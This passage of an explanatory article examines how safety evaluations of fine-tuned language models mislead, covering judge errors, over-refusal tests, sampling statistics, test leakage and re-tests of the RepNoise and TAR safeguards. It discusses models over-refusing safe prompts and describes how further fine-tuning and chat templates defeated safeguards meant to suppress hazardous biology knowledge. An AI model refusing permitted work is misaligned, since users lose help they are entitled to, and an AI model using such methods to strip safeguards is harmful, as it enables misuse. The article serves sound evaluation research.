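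Both trends could be correct, because a model that answers more unsafe prompts but with less dangerous content becomes both more compliant and less harmful. Judge errors could also produce this pattern, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect that less coherent responses from the smaller models affected the labels. In one published example, the tuned Llama-1B responded to a question about tampering with food by describing how overcooking makes food bitter. Llama Guard labelled this response unsafe, although it seems unlikely to help anyone do harm.

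The choice of questions can reverse a conclusion even when the judge stays the same. With Llama Guard judging both question sets, Llama-8B trained on the GSM8K maths problems had a much lower harm rate than the original model on SORRY-Bench. Its harm rate was higher than the original's on BeaverTails-Intent, the 500 prompts that GPT-4o had classed as clearly harmful.

Both results may be correct, since training may have helped with some kinds of request and hurt with others. An average over both sets would hide this, and whether it showed a gain or a loss could depend on how many prompts each set contributed. Separate results for each set and each category of harm are more useful. The labels on the prompts also need checking. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand, they agreed with 78.

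The harmless prompts used to test for over-refusal have similar problems. Beyer and colleagues point out that some of the larger sets include ambiguous requests, such as one for an email resembling a phishing attempt so that the user can learn the warning signs. A developer may want the model to decline that request, unlike one about popping a balloon, but the test would count a refusal as an error.

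### Refusal or harmless output as the target

Compliance and harm rates give different results because people disagree about what a safe model should do. Some think it should refuse unsafe requests, while others think it may answer in any way that would not help someone cause harm.

OpenAI previously trained its models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the intent that the prompt suggested. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, uses two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks to show how this approach can fail. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. A test made up only of suspicious-sounding prompts would have recorded the refusal as a success and missed that the model gave out the same information when asked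 neutrally.

Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, rewards a response in proportion to both its safety $s$ and its helpfulness $h$, each between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The product of $h$ and $s$ is zero for clearly harmful help, because $s$ is zero, and low for a bare refusal, because $h$ is low. A response can also get a high $h$ by explaining why the model can't help and suggesting a safe alternative. The product therefore discourages the model from refusing everything. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter public account, acknowledges that refusing everything would make a model safe.

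Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one using safe completions and the other using refusals. Human reviewers who were not shown OpenAI's policy compared the models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%. Counting only refusals could not have shown that the more helpful model was at least as safe.

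Yuan and colleagues' automated helpfulness scores are harder to interpret. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark, so a model trained to explain its refusals will tend to score higher. The averages also include only safe responses, so each model's average may be based on different prompts.

Refusal still has advantages as a target. A clear refusal is easier to recognise than a technical detail that would help an attacker. Nobody monitors how people use a downloaded model, so a user could try to combine several partial answers that each seem harmless. *ALTSTEER* takes a middle position, keeping the refusal but adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

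The choice of target also affects what counts as evidence for a claim about fine-tuning. A higher refusal rate alone is weak evidence that training reduced harm, since the original model may already have given harmless answers to the same prompts.

### What reading the responses adds

An apology can make a judge underestimate harm, but judges can also overestimate it. One example comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, behaves badly on many unrelated subjects. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a class project at Georgia Tech, describes a search for this effect after fine-tuning on ordinary data.

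The students fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on datasets that included medical questions, financial advice, customer support and fiction. They asked each model 48 questions, 15 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers using the original researchers' instructions. By that measure, several of the models showed emergent misalignment.

When the students read the answers, they found that the judge had marked many as misaligned when they mainly showed the model carrying over its training format. The model trained on fiction had drifted into storytelling when users asked serious questions, and models trained on structured output had replied in JSON or in SQL, a database language. The students then gave the judge a description of each training dataset and told it to discount such cases. The misalignment rates fell, leaving only traces of emergent misalignment in the finance and fiction models on certain types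 of question.

The new instructions told the judge what to exclude, and the students checked only samples of the results, so the change was not a neutral correction. Some of the excluded answers were dangerous. One model told a user it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. The students attribute this to lost knowledge rather than a malicious persona, which is a good reason to leave it out of a count of emergent misalignment. But the advice could kill someone, so a general safety test should still count it.

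A researcher who had worked on the original study replied to the post, saying that the study's judge instructions were tailored to its models. The instructions included a separate label for irrelevant computer code, because models trained on code sometimes produced it. The researcher added that such errors matter most when comparing models, since one model may produce more irrelevant output than another.

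In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same responses several times, changing the judge model and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. Depending on these choices, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

### Validating a judge on the tuned model's own outputs

A judge's published accuracy may not carry over to a newly tuned model. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges validated on one model's outputs became less accurate on other models and defences, and many performed close to random guessing. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. A tester evaluating fine-tuning needs to do this for both the original and the tuned model, because the judge's errors on either one affect the comparison.

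The readers should not know which model wrote a response. They need a written definition of harm and separate labels for refusals, harmless answers, harmful help and unusable output. The tester can then calculate the judge's error rates for each model. If $p$ is the true harm rate, $m$ the share of harmful responses that the judge misses and $f$ the share of other responses that it wrongly flags, the measured rate $H$ and the corrected estimate of $p$ are

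$$H = p(1-m) + (1-p)f, \qquad p = \frac{H-f}{1-m-f}$$

The figures for HarmBench's classifier show why testers need separate error rates for each model. For the original responses, the correction gives $(0.55-0.22)/0.66 = 50\%$, the true harm rate. For the stories, it gives $(0.39-0.14)/0.50$, again 50%. If a tester applied the error rates from the original responses to the stories, the estimate would be $(0.39-0.22)/0.66$, or 26%, and the harm rate would seem to have roughly halved when only the style had changed.

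A random sample of 100 responses works badly when harm is rare. If 5% of responses are harmful, the sample will contain about five of them, too few to estimate well how many the judge misses. The tester can instead sample separately from the responses the judge labelled safe and those it labelled harmful, then weight the results by the size of each group. Reading the "safe" group is essential for refusal-trained models, because responses that apologise and then give harmful help would end up there.

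A tester can also adapt Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment by removing the opening apology from responses that go on to say something else and rerunning the judge. If many verdicts change, the judge is reacting to the apology.

High agreement between the judge and human readers is not enough if the questions are faulty. DeceptionBench, a test of deceptive behaviour, had a reported human agreement of 97.1%. Gupta and colleagues read its scenarios and found that 18% lacked the facts needed to establish the correct answer.

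## Chance, selection and leaked test data

Even with a perfect judge and sound questions, a safety score can improve by chance. A test covers only a sample of the prompts people might send, and both training and text generation involve randomness. Developers can also inflate a score without meaning to, by reporting the best of many checkpoints or by testing on prompts that resemble the training data.

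### What a few hundred prompts can show

Suppose a model gives harmful help on 75 of 150 prompts. Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58% for its true rate of harmful help on prompts of this kind. If testers repeated the test many times with new prompts, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

A perfect score leaves uncertainty too. If the true rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 prompts is $(1-p)^{60}$. The upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

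$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.025, \qquad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/60} \approx 6.0\%$$

The zero failures in Chen and colleagues' 60-question pilot are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 6%. This upper limit would be 1.8% with no failures in 200 prompts and 0.7% with none in 500.

These intervals are too narrow if many of the prompts are near-copies of each other. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of AdvBench's prompts are near-identical to others in the set at a similarity threshold of 0.95, so its 520 prompts provide less information than 520 distinct requests would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends grouping related questions into clusters when calculating the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. On one reading test with several questions per passage, this made the standard error three times as large. A safety test that includes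 each question in two languages needs the same correction.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Beyer and colleagues also re-examined the over-refusal results in the 2024 comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They estimated from a published chart that o1 answered 232 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and Claude answered 222. Their significance test gave a p-value of 0.12, which means that two equally good models would differ by at least this much in about 12% of tests. The public data therefore didn't establish that o1 refuses safe prompts less often. Beyer and colleagues still consider the original study's overall findings sound because it also used larger internal tests.

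Their calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of prompts. But both models answered the same 250 prompts, some of which are hard for almost any model. A paired comparison accounts for this by counting only the prompts on which the two models' results differ. If Claude had failed on all 18 of the prompts that o1 failed on, plus 10 more, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.002. If the two models had failed on completely different prompts, it would be about 0.18. The two totals alone don't show how many failures the models shared.

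The same method applies to a model before and after fine-tuning. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the original model gave harmful help, $c$ the number on which only the tuned model did, and $n$ the number of prompts. The fall in the harmful-compliance rate and its approximate standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Suppose that the original complied with 20 of 200 harmful prompts and the tuned model with 10. An unpaired calculation puts the fall at 5 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 10.1. The paired result depends on how much the failures overlap:

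| Only the original complied | Only the tuned model complied | Both complied | Fall (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| 12 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1.4 to 8.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 5 | −0.3 to 10.3 |

A fine-tuned model usually resembles its starting point, so the first two rows are more likely than the third. Readers cannot make this calculation if developers publish only the two rates. To find the standard error of a change in the refusal gap, the tester can calculate one paired standard error for the harmful prompts and another for the benign prompts, then take the square root of the sum of their squares.

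Testing each category of a benchmark separately also makes false alarms more likely. SORRY-Bench has 44 categories, so if training changed nothing and each category had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about two would appear to have changed on average. Correcting for the number of comparisons can show that apparent differences are not statistically significant. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied such a correction to a ranking of nine models on a general knowledge test and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

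### Training seeds, temperature and repeated runs

A confidence interval based on prompts describes one checkpoint and doesn't show what would happen if the developer trained the model again. Training software makes its random choices from a starting number called a seed, which can determine the order of the training examples and the initial values in LoRA's matrices.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much such choices matter. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general instruction sets, Alpaca and Dolly, each with 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They repeated each training run with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Together with further Llama runs on answers the model had generated itself, this produced 150 checkpoints,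 which they tested on SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe prompts.

The largest reported effect of the seed was in Llama trained on Dolly for four passes, where the harmful-compliance rate ranged from 73% to 82% across five runs. Some of that range comes from randomness in generating the responses. A nine-point range over five runs suggests a standard deviation of roughly four points. If two training methods both varied this much, comparing one run of each could give a difference that is wrong by about 11 points in either direction. Most of the other combinations varied less.

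Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), and higher values give less likely tokens a better chance. For the Llama models, the average harmful-compliance rate was always higher at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while Mistral showed no clear effect. The Llama results for individual seeds overlapped so much between the two temperatures that a researcher who used only one seed might have reached the opposite conclusion.

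Fraser and colleagues also tested the same checkpoints five times at a temperature of 0.7. The fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more than the originals'. When asked for abuse aimed at foreign students, a fine-tuned Llama model criticised the user for the request in one response and wrote the abuse in another.

The main result was clear despite this noise. Ordinary fine-tuning raised harmful compliance substantially in every combination of model and dataset, while training Llama on its own answers raised it far less. A claimed improvement of a few points may be too small to distinguish from this noise.

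Results for individual prompts are less stable than the overall score. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open-weight models 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, running each prompt five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose label changed at least once in the five runs.

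| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

In theory, greedy decoding gives the same text every time, but small rounding differences in the hardware can change a token. Some of the label changes at temperature zero also came from the judge. Copyright requests were by far the least stable category, as they were in Zhang's study of judge instructions.

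Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at a temperature of 1.0. He warns that the models may have become less coherent, in which case the low rate reflects unusable output rather than improved safety.

These label changes also affect paired comparisons, because two runs of an unchanged model would disagree on some prompts. Testers can run the original model twice to see how many disagreements arise without any training. Generating several responses per prompt reduces this noise, but only up to a point. If each prompt has $K$ responses, Miller's formula for the variance of the average score is

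$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{prompts}} + \frac{V_{\text{responses}}}{K}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{prompts}}$ is the variation between prompts and $V_{\text{responses}}$ the average variation between responses to one prompt. Extra responses shrink only the second term, so five responses to each of 200 prompts are not worth 1,000 separate prompts. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under test.

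The number of training runs a developer needs depends on the claim. For a claim about an open-weight release, the developer can thoroughly test the checkpoint that users download, without retraining it. To show that a training method makes models safer, the developer needs to train with several random seeds, both for the new method and for whatever it is compared with. *HARC* (2026), for instance, reports three seeds for its own method but only one for each rival method, so readers can't tell how much luck affected the rivals' scores. Changing the seed has changed results in tests of RepNoise and TAR, two methods for making safeguards harder to remove.

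### Picking the best checkpoint

Suppose that a developer saves 20 checkpoints, the number that Vishnubhotla and colleagues' set-up produces for each model and dataset. All 20 have a true harm rate of 10%, and the developer tests each on 200 prompts. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/200}$, or 2.1 points. Among 20 independent scores, the lowest is on average about 1.87 standard errors below the true rate:

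$$10\% - 1.87 \times 2.1\% \approx 6\%$$

If the original model also had a harm rate of 10%, the developer could report that training had cut harm by about 40%, although none of the checkpoints is safer than the original. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

In practice the effect is usually smaller, because developers test all the checkpoints on the same prompts. An unusually hard set of prompts raises every checkpoint's score, so the errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two checkpoints' errors is $\rho$, the expected advantage of the best one is multiplied by about $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.75$, the best checkpoint would score about 8% instead of 6%.

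In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found this kind of similarity in 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Checkpoints from a single training run are probably even more similar.

The remaining bias can be large. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, randomly split the tasks of 14 capability benchmarks in half, used one half to find the top model, and scored that model again on the other half. The two scores differed by 2.38 points on average. Halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks.

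Testing the chosen model on a set of questions that played no part in the choice removes selection bias completely. *PragReST* (2026), a study of how models learn implied meanings, chose its checkpoints using questions that shared no items with the final benchmarks. The bias can return if the developer looks at the final result and chooses again.

Choosing a system message or prompt wording by its score creates the same bias. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that reporting the score used to pick the winning prompt could change the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default.

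Selection can also put a new model at a disadvantage. If the current model was chosen because it scored best on a set of prompts, that score probably overstates its performance, and a replacement has to beat it. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, reusing the same prompts to test a replacement doesn't increase the risk of approving one that is no better.

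Selecting prompts, like selecting models, can bias a comparison. Suppose a tester keeps only the prompts on which the original model complied in a single run. The model's harmful-compliance rate on those prompts is 100% by construction, but a second run would probably give a lower rate because some responses change from run to run. To avoid counting this drop as a benefit of training, the tester has to run the original model again on the chosen prompts.

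### Leaked test data

Leakage means that information about the test has reached the training data. In the simplest case, both contain the same prompts. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports such a check of a safety training corpus against three tests:

| Test | Prompts that overlapped with the training data |
|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 196 of 1,000, including 185 exact matches |
| AdvBench | 2 of 520 |
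| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 3 of 200 |

The study then reported its BeaverTails results only for the prompts that didn't overlap. If a model had learned to refuse all 196 leaked prompts but still complied with 20% of the others, its measured compliance rate on the full set would have been 16%.

Leaks can happen by accident because safety datasets often include material from one another. JailbreakBench, for example, overlaps with AdvBench. Collections of real conversations can also contain test questions that users have pasted into a chatbot. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites WildChat, a large collection of chats, as an example of training data that contains prompts from safety tests.

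The usual check searches for long runs of words that appear in both the training and the test data, but it misses paraphrases and translations. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a model for screening prompts, reports 21.3% overlap with one of its test sets and states that its search could not detect translated prompts. When the developers tried a stricter rule for near-matches, it removed too many harmless examples that they had deliberately paired with harmful ones. Safety training needs these harmless examples, so filtering on similarity alone can harm the training.

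The base model's training data may also contain the test prompts, and outsiders often cannot check. Such a leak affects the scores both before and after fine-tuning, whereas a leak into the fine-tuning data affects only the later score, so its effect can look like an improvement.

### Memorised prompts and learned style

A model that has memorised its training prompts should do worse on new prompts from the same dataset, but one that has learned the dataset's style can do well on them and still fail on prompts written by other people.

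Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, showed how large this second effect can be. He combined 18 datasets totalling 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B. He measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.997 on new prompts from the training datasets, but fell to 0.912 when he left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it.

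For this test he merged two closely related datasets, which left 17. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could often label a prompt correctly by recognising its dataset. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Neither classifier was a model trained to refuse, but refusal training on the same kind of data would offer the same shortcut.

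Beyer and colleagues looked for signs of a learned style in models with extra safety training. In HarmBench, each harmful prompt has a target response, and almost all of these targets begin with "Sure, here". Some automated attacks search for prompts that make the model produce the target. For one harmless request, to write a blog post about using a software library, the researchers calculated each model's loss on a helpful reply with this opening, both for the whole target sentence and for the first token alone.

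Many of the safety-trained models had extremely high losses, even though there was nothing to refuse. Beyer and colleagues published the losses only as bar charts, without printed values. For scale, a first-token loss of 10 would mean that the model gave that token a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Beyer and colleagues suggest that the models' training data probably contained similar openings. A model that had learned to avoid the phrase would resist attacks that try to elicit it, but it might still give harmful help with a different opening.

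The test is weak evidence that leakage inflates safety scores, although the paper cites it for that claim. It used a single harmless prompt, measured no change in harmful compliance, and didn't examine the training data. The paper's discussion of R2D2 provides more direct evidence. This model was trained to resist one attack that aims for the dataset's target responses, and it also held up fairly well against others of that kind. However, it remained vulnerable to an attack that relies much less on those responses.

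### Ways to split the data

The way a developer separates training data from test data determines which kinds of leakage can still affect the score:

| Split | What the developer keeps out of training | What can still inflate the score |
|---|---|---|
| By prompt | The exact test prompts | Paraphrases and near-copies |
| By group of similar prompts | Paraphrases and near-copies as well | Familiar topics and the dataset's style |
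| By topic | Whole subjects, such as fraud | The dataset's style |
| By source | Whole datasets | Prompts copied between datasets, and habits common to many of them |
| By format | Whole formats, such as multiple choice | Familiar requests in a new layout |

Splitting the prompts at random is the easiest method and the weakest. AdvBench contains so many near-copies that a random split would put versions of the same request in both the training and test sets. Harmful prompts and their matched benign versions should also stay in the same set. Otherwise a model may refuse a harmless test prompt because it saw the harmful version in training.

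Developers can combine several splits. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) tested tuned models on prompts held back from three over-refusal datasets, then on two further, unfamiliar datasets. If a model does well on the first group and badly on the second, it has probably learned something specific to the training sources. It may still be safer on requests that resemble those sources, but the result doesn't support a broader claim.

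### When a small test is enough

Beyer and colleagues call for larger datasets but also explain the advantages of small ones. Some automated attacks need hundreds of thousands of computations per prompt, too many for academic groups to run on thousands of prompts. Small tests let researchers try more ideas, and they are enough when the effect is large. If an attack succeeds on all 50 prompts in a test, the 95% interval for its true success rate starts at about 93%. But 50 prompts would be nearly useless for showing that training had cut a harm rate from 10% to 5%.

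Some researchers propose that each new dataset should come with a small development set for quick experiments and a full set for the main claims. A developer could then compare checkpoints on the development set and test only the chosen one on the full set. They see a risk that researchers will come to accept results from the small set as sufficient. Saving compute is a weak reason to keep an over-refusal test small, because each harmless prompt needs only one response and no attack.

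## Repeating published evaluations of safeguards

A published safety result may depend on one training run, one prompt format and one way of reading the answers. Researchers can check this by retesting the same released model with these details changed. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) did so in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* for RepNoise and TAR, two methods meant to keep an open-weight model safe even after someone trains it further. The study, first published in December 2024, tested RepNoise on a version of Llama 2 from 2023 and TAR on a version of Llama 3 from 2024.

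### What the two methods claimed

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed RepNoise to remove information about harmful material from a model. The method trains the model until its internal activity on harmful text resembles random noise, while training on harmless text preserves its other abilities. They tested it by training the protected model on up to 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. A classifier then scored its responses from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The unprotected Llama 2's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the training settings, while the protected model's final score was between 0.08 and 0.13. Rosati and colleagues also reported that the protection failed under some conditions, such as training on harmful questions from a different dataset.

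*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance). The developer first suppresses hazardous knowledge, then simulates attempts to train it back in and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. The main test is WMDP, on which a successful safeguard keeps the model's accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing.

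According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers originally claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of further training (a step is one update of the weights), and tested it in 28 ways. In the revised paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps and report 26 tests. They report that the unprotected model answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly, and the TAR model as released answered 28.1%. After further training, the TAR model averaged 35.2% across the 26 tests.

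### The same biology questions with a chat template

TAR's developers released two checkpoints of their biology model. Qi and colleagues began by testing the first on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. The standard procedure presents each question and its four options as plain text, without a chat template. It then records whichever letter, A, B, C or D, has the highest probability as the next token, so the model never writes a response. The first checkpoint scored 24.0%, about what guessing would give.

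Qi and colleagues then wrapped the same questions in Llama 3's chat template. The model mostly responded in free text, which might not begin with a letter, so they had GPT-4o and, separately, human readers find the chosen answer in the full response. Accuracy was above 45% with both. A model that guessed on this many questions would score between about 23% and 27% in 95% of tests, so luck can't explain the result. If the model knew some of the answers and guessed evenly among the options for the rest, a score of 45% would mean that it knew about 27% of the answers.

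The chat template affects what the model generates. People normally use a chat model with its template, so a plain-text test can miss knowledge that an ordinary user would get. Reading the full response lets the tester detect answers that come after the first token. If a response begins with "The correct answer is", the letter comes several tokens later. At the first position, all four letters may be improbable, and their ranking by probability may have little to do with the answer the model goes on to give.

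The next table gives the accuracy when the software reads only the first token. The start marker is a special token for the beginning of a text. The standard procedure leaves this token out.

| Model | Plain text | Plain text, start marker | Template | Template, start marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Llama 3 | 71.1% | 73.2% | 56.5% | 50.2% |
| TAR, first checkpoint | 24.0% | 39.8% | 30.0% | 35.4% |
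| TAR, second checkpoint | 28.1% | 24.3% | 25.1% | 25.1% |

The unprotected model scored 21 points lower with the template and the start marker than with plain text, although nobody had removed any of its knowledge. A change of format between two tests could therefore look like successful unlearning.

The start marker also had a large effect on the first TAR checkpoint. It raised the score from 24.0% to 39.8% by itself, more than the template did alone. Qi and colleagues used the marker only in their tests with the template. The jump from about 25% to above 45% therefore combines the effects of the template, the marker and the way of reading the answer. This doesn't weaken the conclusion that the first checkpoint still had much of the knowledge, since none of the three gives the model any information about biology.

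Reading the full response sometimes gives a lower score than comparing the probabilities of the answer letters. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a model after a different unlearning method. They put automatically generated text before each question to bring out suppressed knowledge. Accuracy on the biology questions was 53.9% when they compared the letters' probabilities and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. A tester who used only written answers would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, even though the letter probabilities suggested it was still there.

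The answer format can change which of two methods looks better. In another experiment by Feng and colleagues, two unlearning methods both made it slightly harder to get the correct letter from the model. When the model had to write out the answer, one method still made the correct answer harder to get, but the other tended to make it easier to get than in the original model. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results for every format side by side.

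### The second checkpoint and its side effects

TAR's developers released the second checkpoint independently, after Qi and colleagues had finished testing the first. The developers had found many biology examples in the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, and removed them before training again. This fixed the format problem. The second checkpoint scored close to 25% in all four set-ups in the table, with no jump when Qi and colleagues used the template and read the full response. Its score of 28.1% in the standard procedure matches the figure in TAR's revised paper.

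But the second checkpoint did worse on harmless biology. Qi and colleagues asked each model 100 basic questions, such as what microbiology is, and used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the responses. Perplexity was 3.8 for the unprotected model, 5.0 for the first checkpoint and 16.4 for the second. It is only a rough sign of fluency, but the published examples leave little doubt that the second checkpoint was less fluent. When asked about microbiology, it generated a string of unrelated word fragments in several languages. The 16.4 was also its best result across four prompt set-ups, with the other three giving perplexities between 45.0 and 91.6.

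These harmless questions serve as a control for WMDP, as matched benign prompts do for a refusal test. A model can score low on WMDP because it lacks hazardous knowledge or because it can no longer discuss biology, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. The second checkpoint had lost at least some of its ability to discuss biology.

Qi and colleagues also ran a wider set of tests, including HumanEval (programming problems), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) and HEx-PHI (another set of harmful requests).

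| Test | Unprotected | TAR, first checkpoint | TAR, second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K, school maths | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH, reasoning | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful compliance | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI, harmful compliance | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

TAR's developers had used MMLU to check general ability in this setting, and scores fell by only about 10 points. These scores probably didn't reflect the rest of the damage because, as with BoolQ, the software only compares the probabilities of the possible answers. GSM8K requires a written solution with the final answer in a set place, and Qi and colleagues found that the TAR models often produced nonsense instead.

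Some of the apparent loss of ability may come from the format. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a released TAR model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It scored about 18%, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. They attribute 8 points of this 27-point fall to answers that didn't follow the requested format. The other 19 points came from wrong answers, so most of the loss was real.

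The rise in harmful compliance is more surprising in a safeguard. TAR's biology version targets knowledge of biological weapons, and Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have overwritten some of Llama 3's earlier refusal training. Judge errors are unlikely to explain the whole increase. The TAR models often produced nonsense, which the judge could have counted as compliance, but compliance also rose on HEx-PHI, where a different judge, GPT-4, scored the responses and only those with the highest harmfulness score counted.

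The figures for the TAR models are also generous, because Qi and colleagues tested each model with and without the start marker and reported the better result for each test. For the second checkpoint, adding the marker cut the BBH score from 24.9% to 0.2% and the HumanEval score from 21.1% to zero. The unprotected model's scores on those two tests changed by little more than a percentage point.

### Five runs instead of one

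The order of the training examples is another source of chance in tests of whether a safeguard survives further training. Rosati and colleagues' code kept that order fixed and used greedy decoding, so every repeat gave the same result. Qi and colleagues used the same code, data, settings and RepNoise checkpoint, but shuffled the examples and ran each test five times.

The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, and Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores when they removed the shuffling. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the unprotected Llama 2 after the same training.

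They also repeated three of TAR's original tests on the second checkpoint, again with five runs each. TAR's developers had reported that accuracy on the biology questions stayed near 25% in two of these tests and reached about 45% in the third. All three figures were within the range of the new runs, but at least one run in every test exceeded 60%. The original results were therefore genuine and could come from a single run, but they did not support a claim that the safeguard would hold.

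A short calculation illustrates why. Suppose that further training defeats a safeguard in 30% of runs. A developer who tries once will see no problem 70% of the time. Someone who wants to misuse the model can keep trying, and the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

Five runs is also a small sample. Even if the safeguard holds in all five, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate extends to about 52%.

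The average over several seeds is a sensible summary for an ordinary claim that a training method improves safety, but a claim that nobody can remove a safeguard depends on the worst run, since a person who modifies the model can keep whichever version works. Averaging over different tests can also hide failures. Qi and colleagues note that 20 of TAR's original 28 tests on biology were variants of one approach on the same data, and that only two used the kind of training that largely defeated TAR. If 26 tests left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 70%, the average would be about 28%.

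Errors in the set-up can also affect the result. About 75% of the questions in RepNoise's test set also appeared in its training data. When Qi and colleagues used training and test sets that did not overlap, along with their own training code, the protected and unprotected models again did not differ significantly after harmful training.

Tests of durability can also make a safeguard look weaker than it is. Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmless data could restore much of the suppressed behaviour, and they argue that the information had never left the model. But Feng and colleagues show that training can raise accuracy even when the model has no hidden knowledge to recover. They trained a small model on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors, and its accuracy also rose on questions about other invented authors, whom it couldn't have known about. The questions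 must have shared cues that helped the model guess. Such cues probably don't explain Qi and colleagues' results, since TAR's accuracy often returned most of the way to the original model's, but they could entirely explain a smaller rise.

Another error is to count a safeguard as defeated when the modified model has become too incapable to help anyone. Hossain and colleagues searched for the training settings that gave the highest harmfulness scores. When they set no limit on the loss of ability, training with the settings from one search cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. Their main results therefore include only modified models that kept at least 90% of their original MMLU-Pro score.

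### Behaviour at release and after modification

A developer can claim that a model behaves more safely as released, or that it will stay safe after someone modifies it. The two claims need separate evidence, and most safety fine-tuning supports only a claim about the released model. For instance, if someone later trained the model from Chen and colleagues' pilot to comply with harmful requests again, the pilot's result would still hold for the version that was tested.

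The only claimed benefit of RepNoise was durability. Rosati and colleagues state that it neither improves nor worsens the safety of the released model, and the harmfulness score was 0.05 with and without it. When the protection fails, the developer loses that benefit, but the released model is still as safe as the Llama 2 model it came from.

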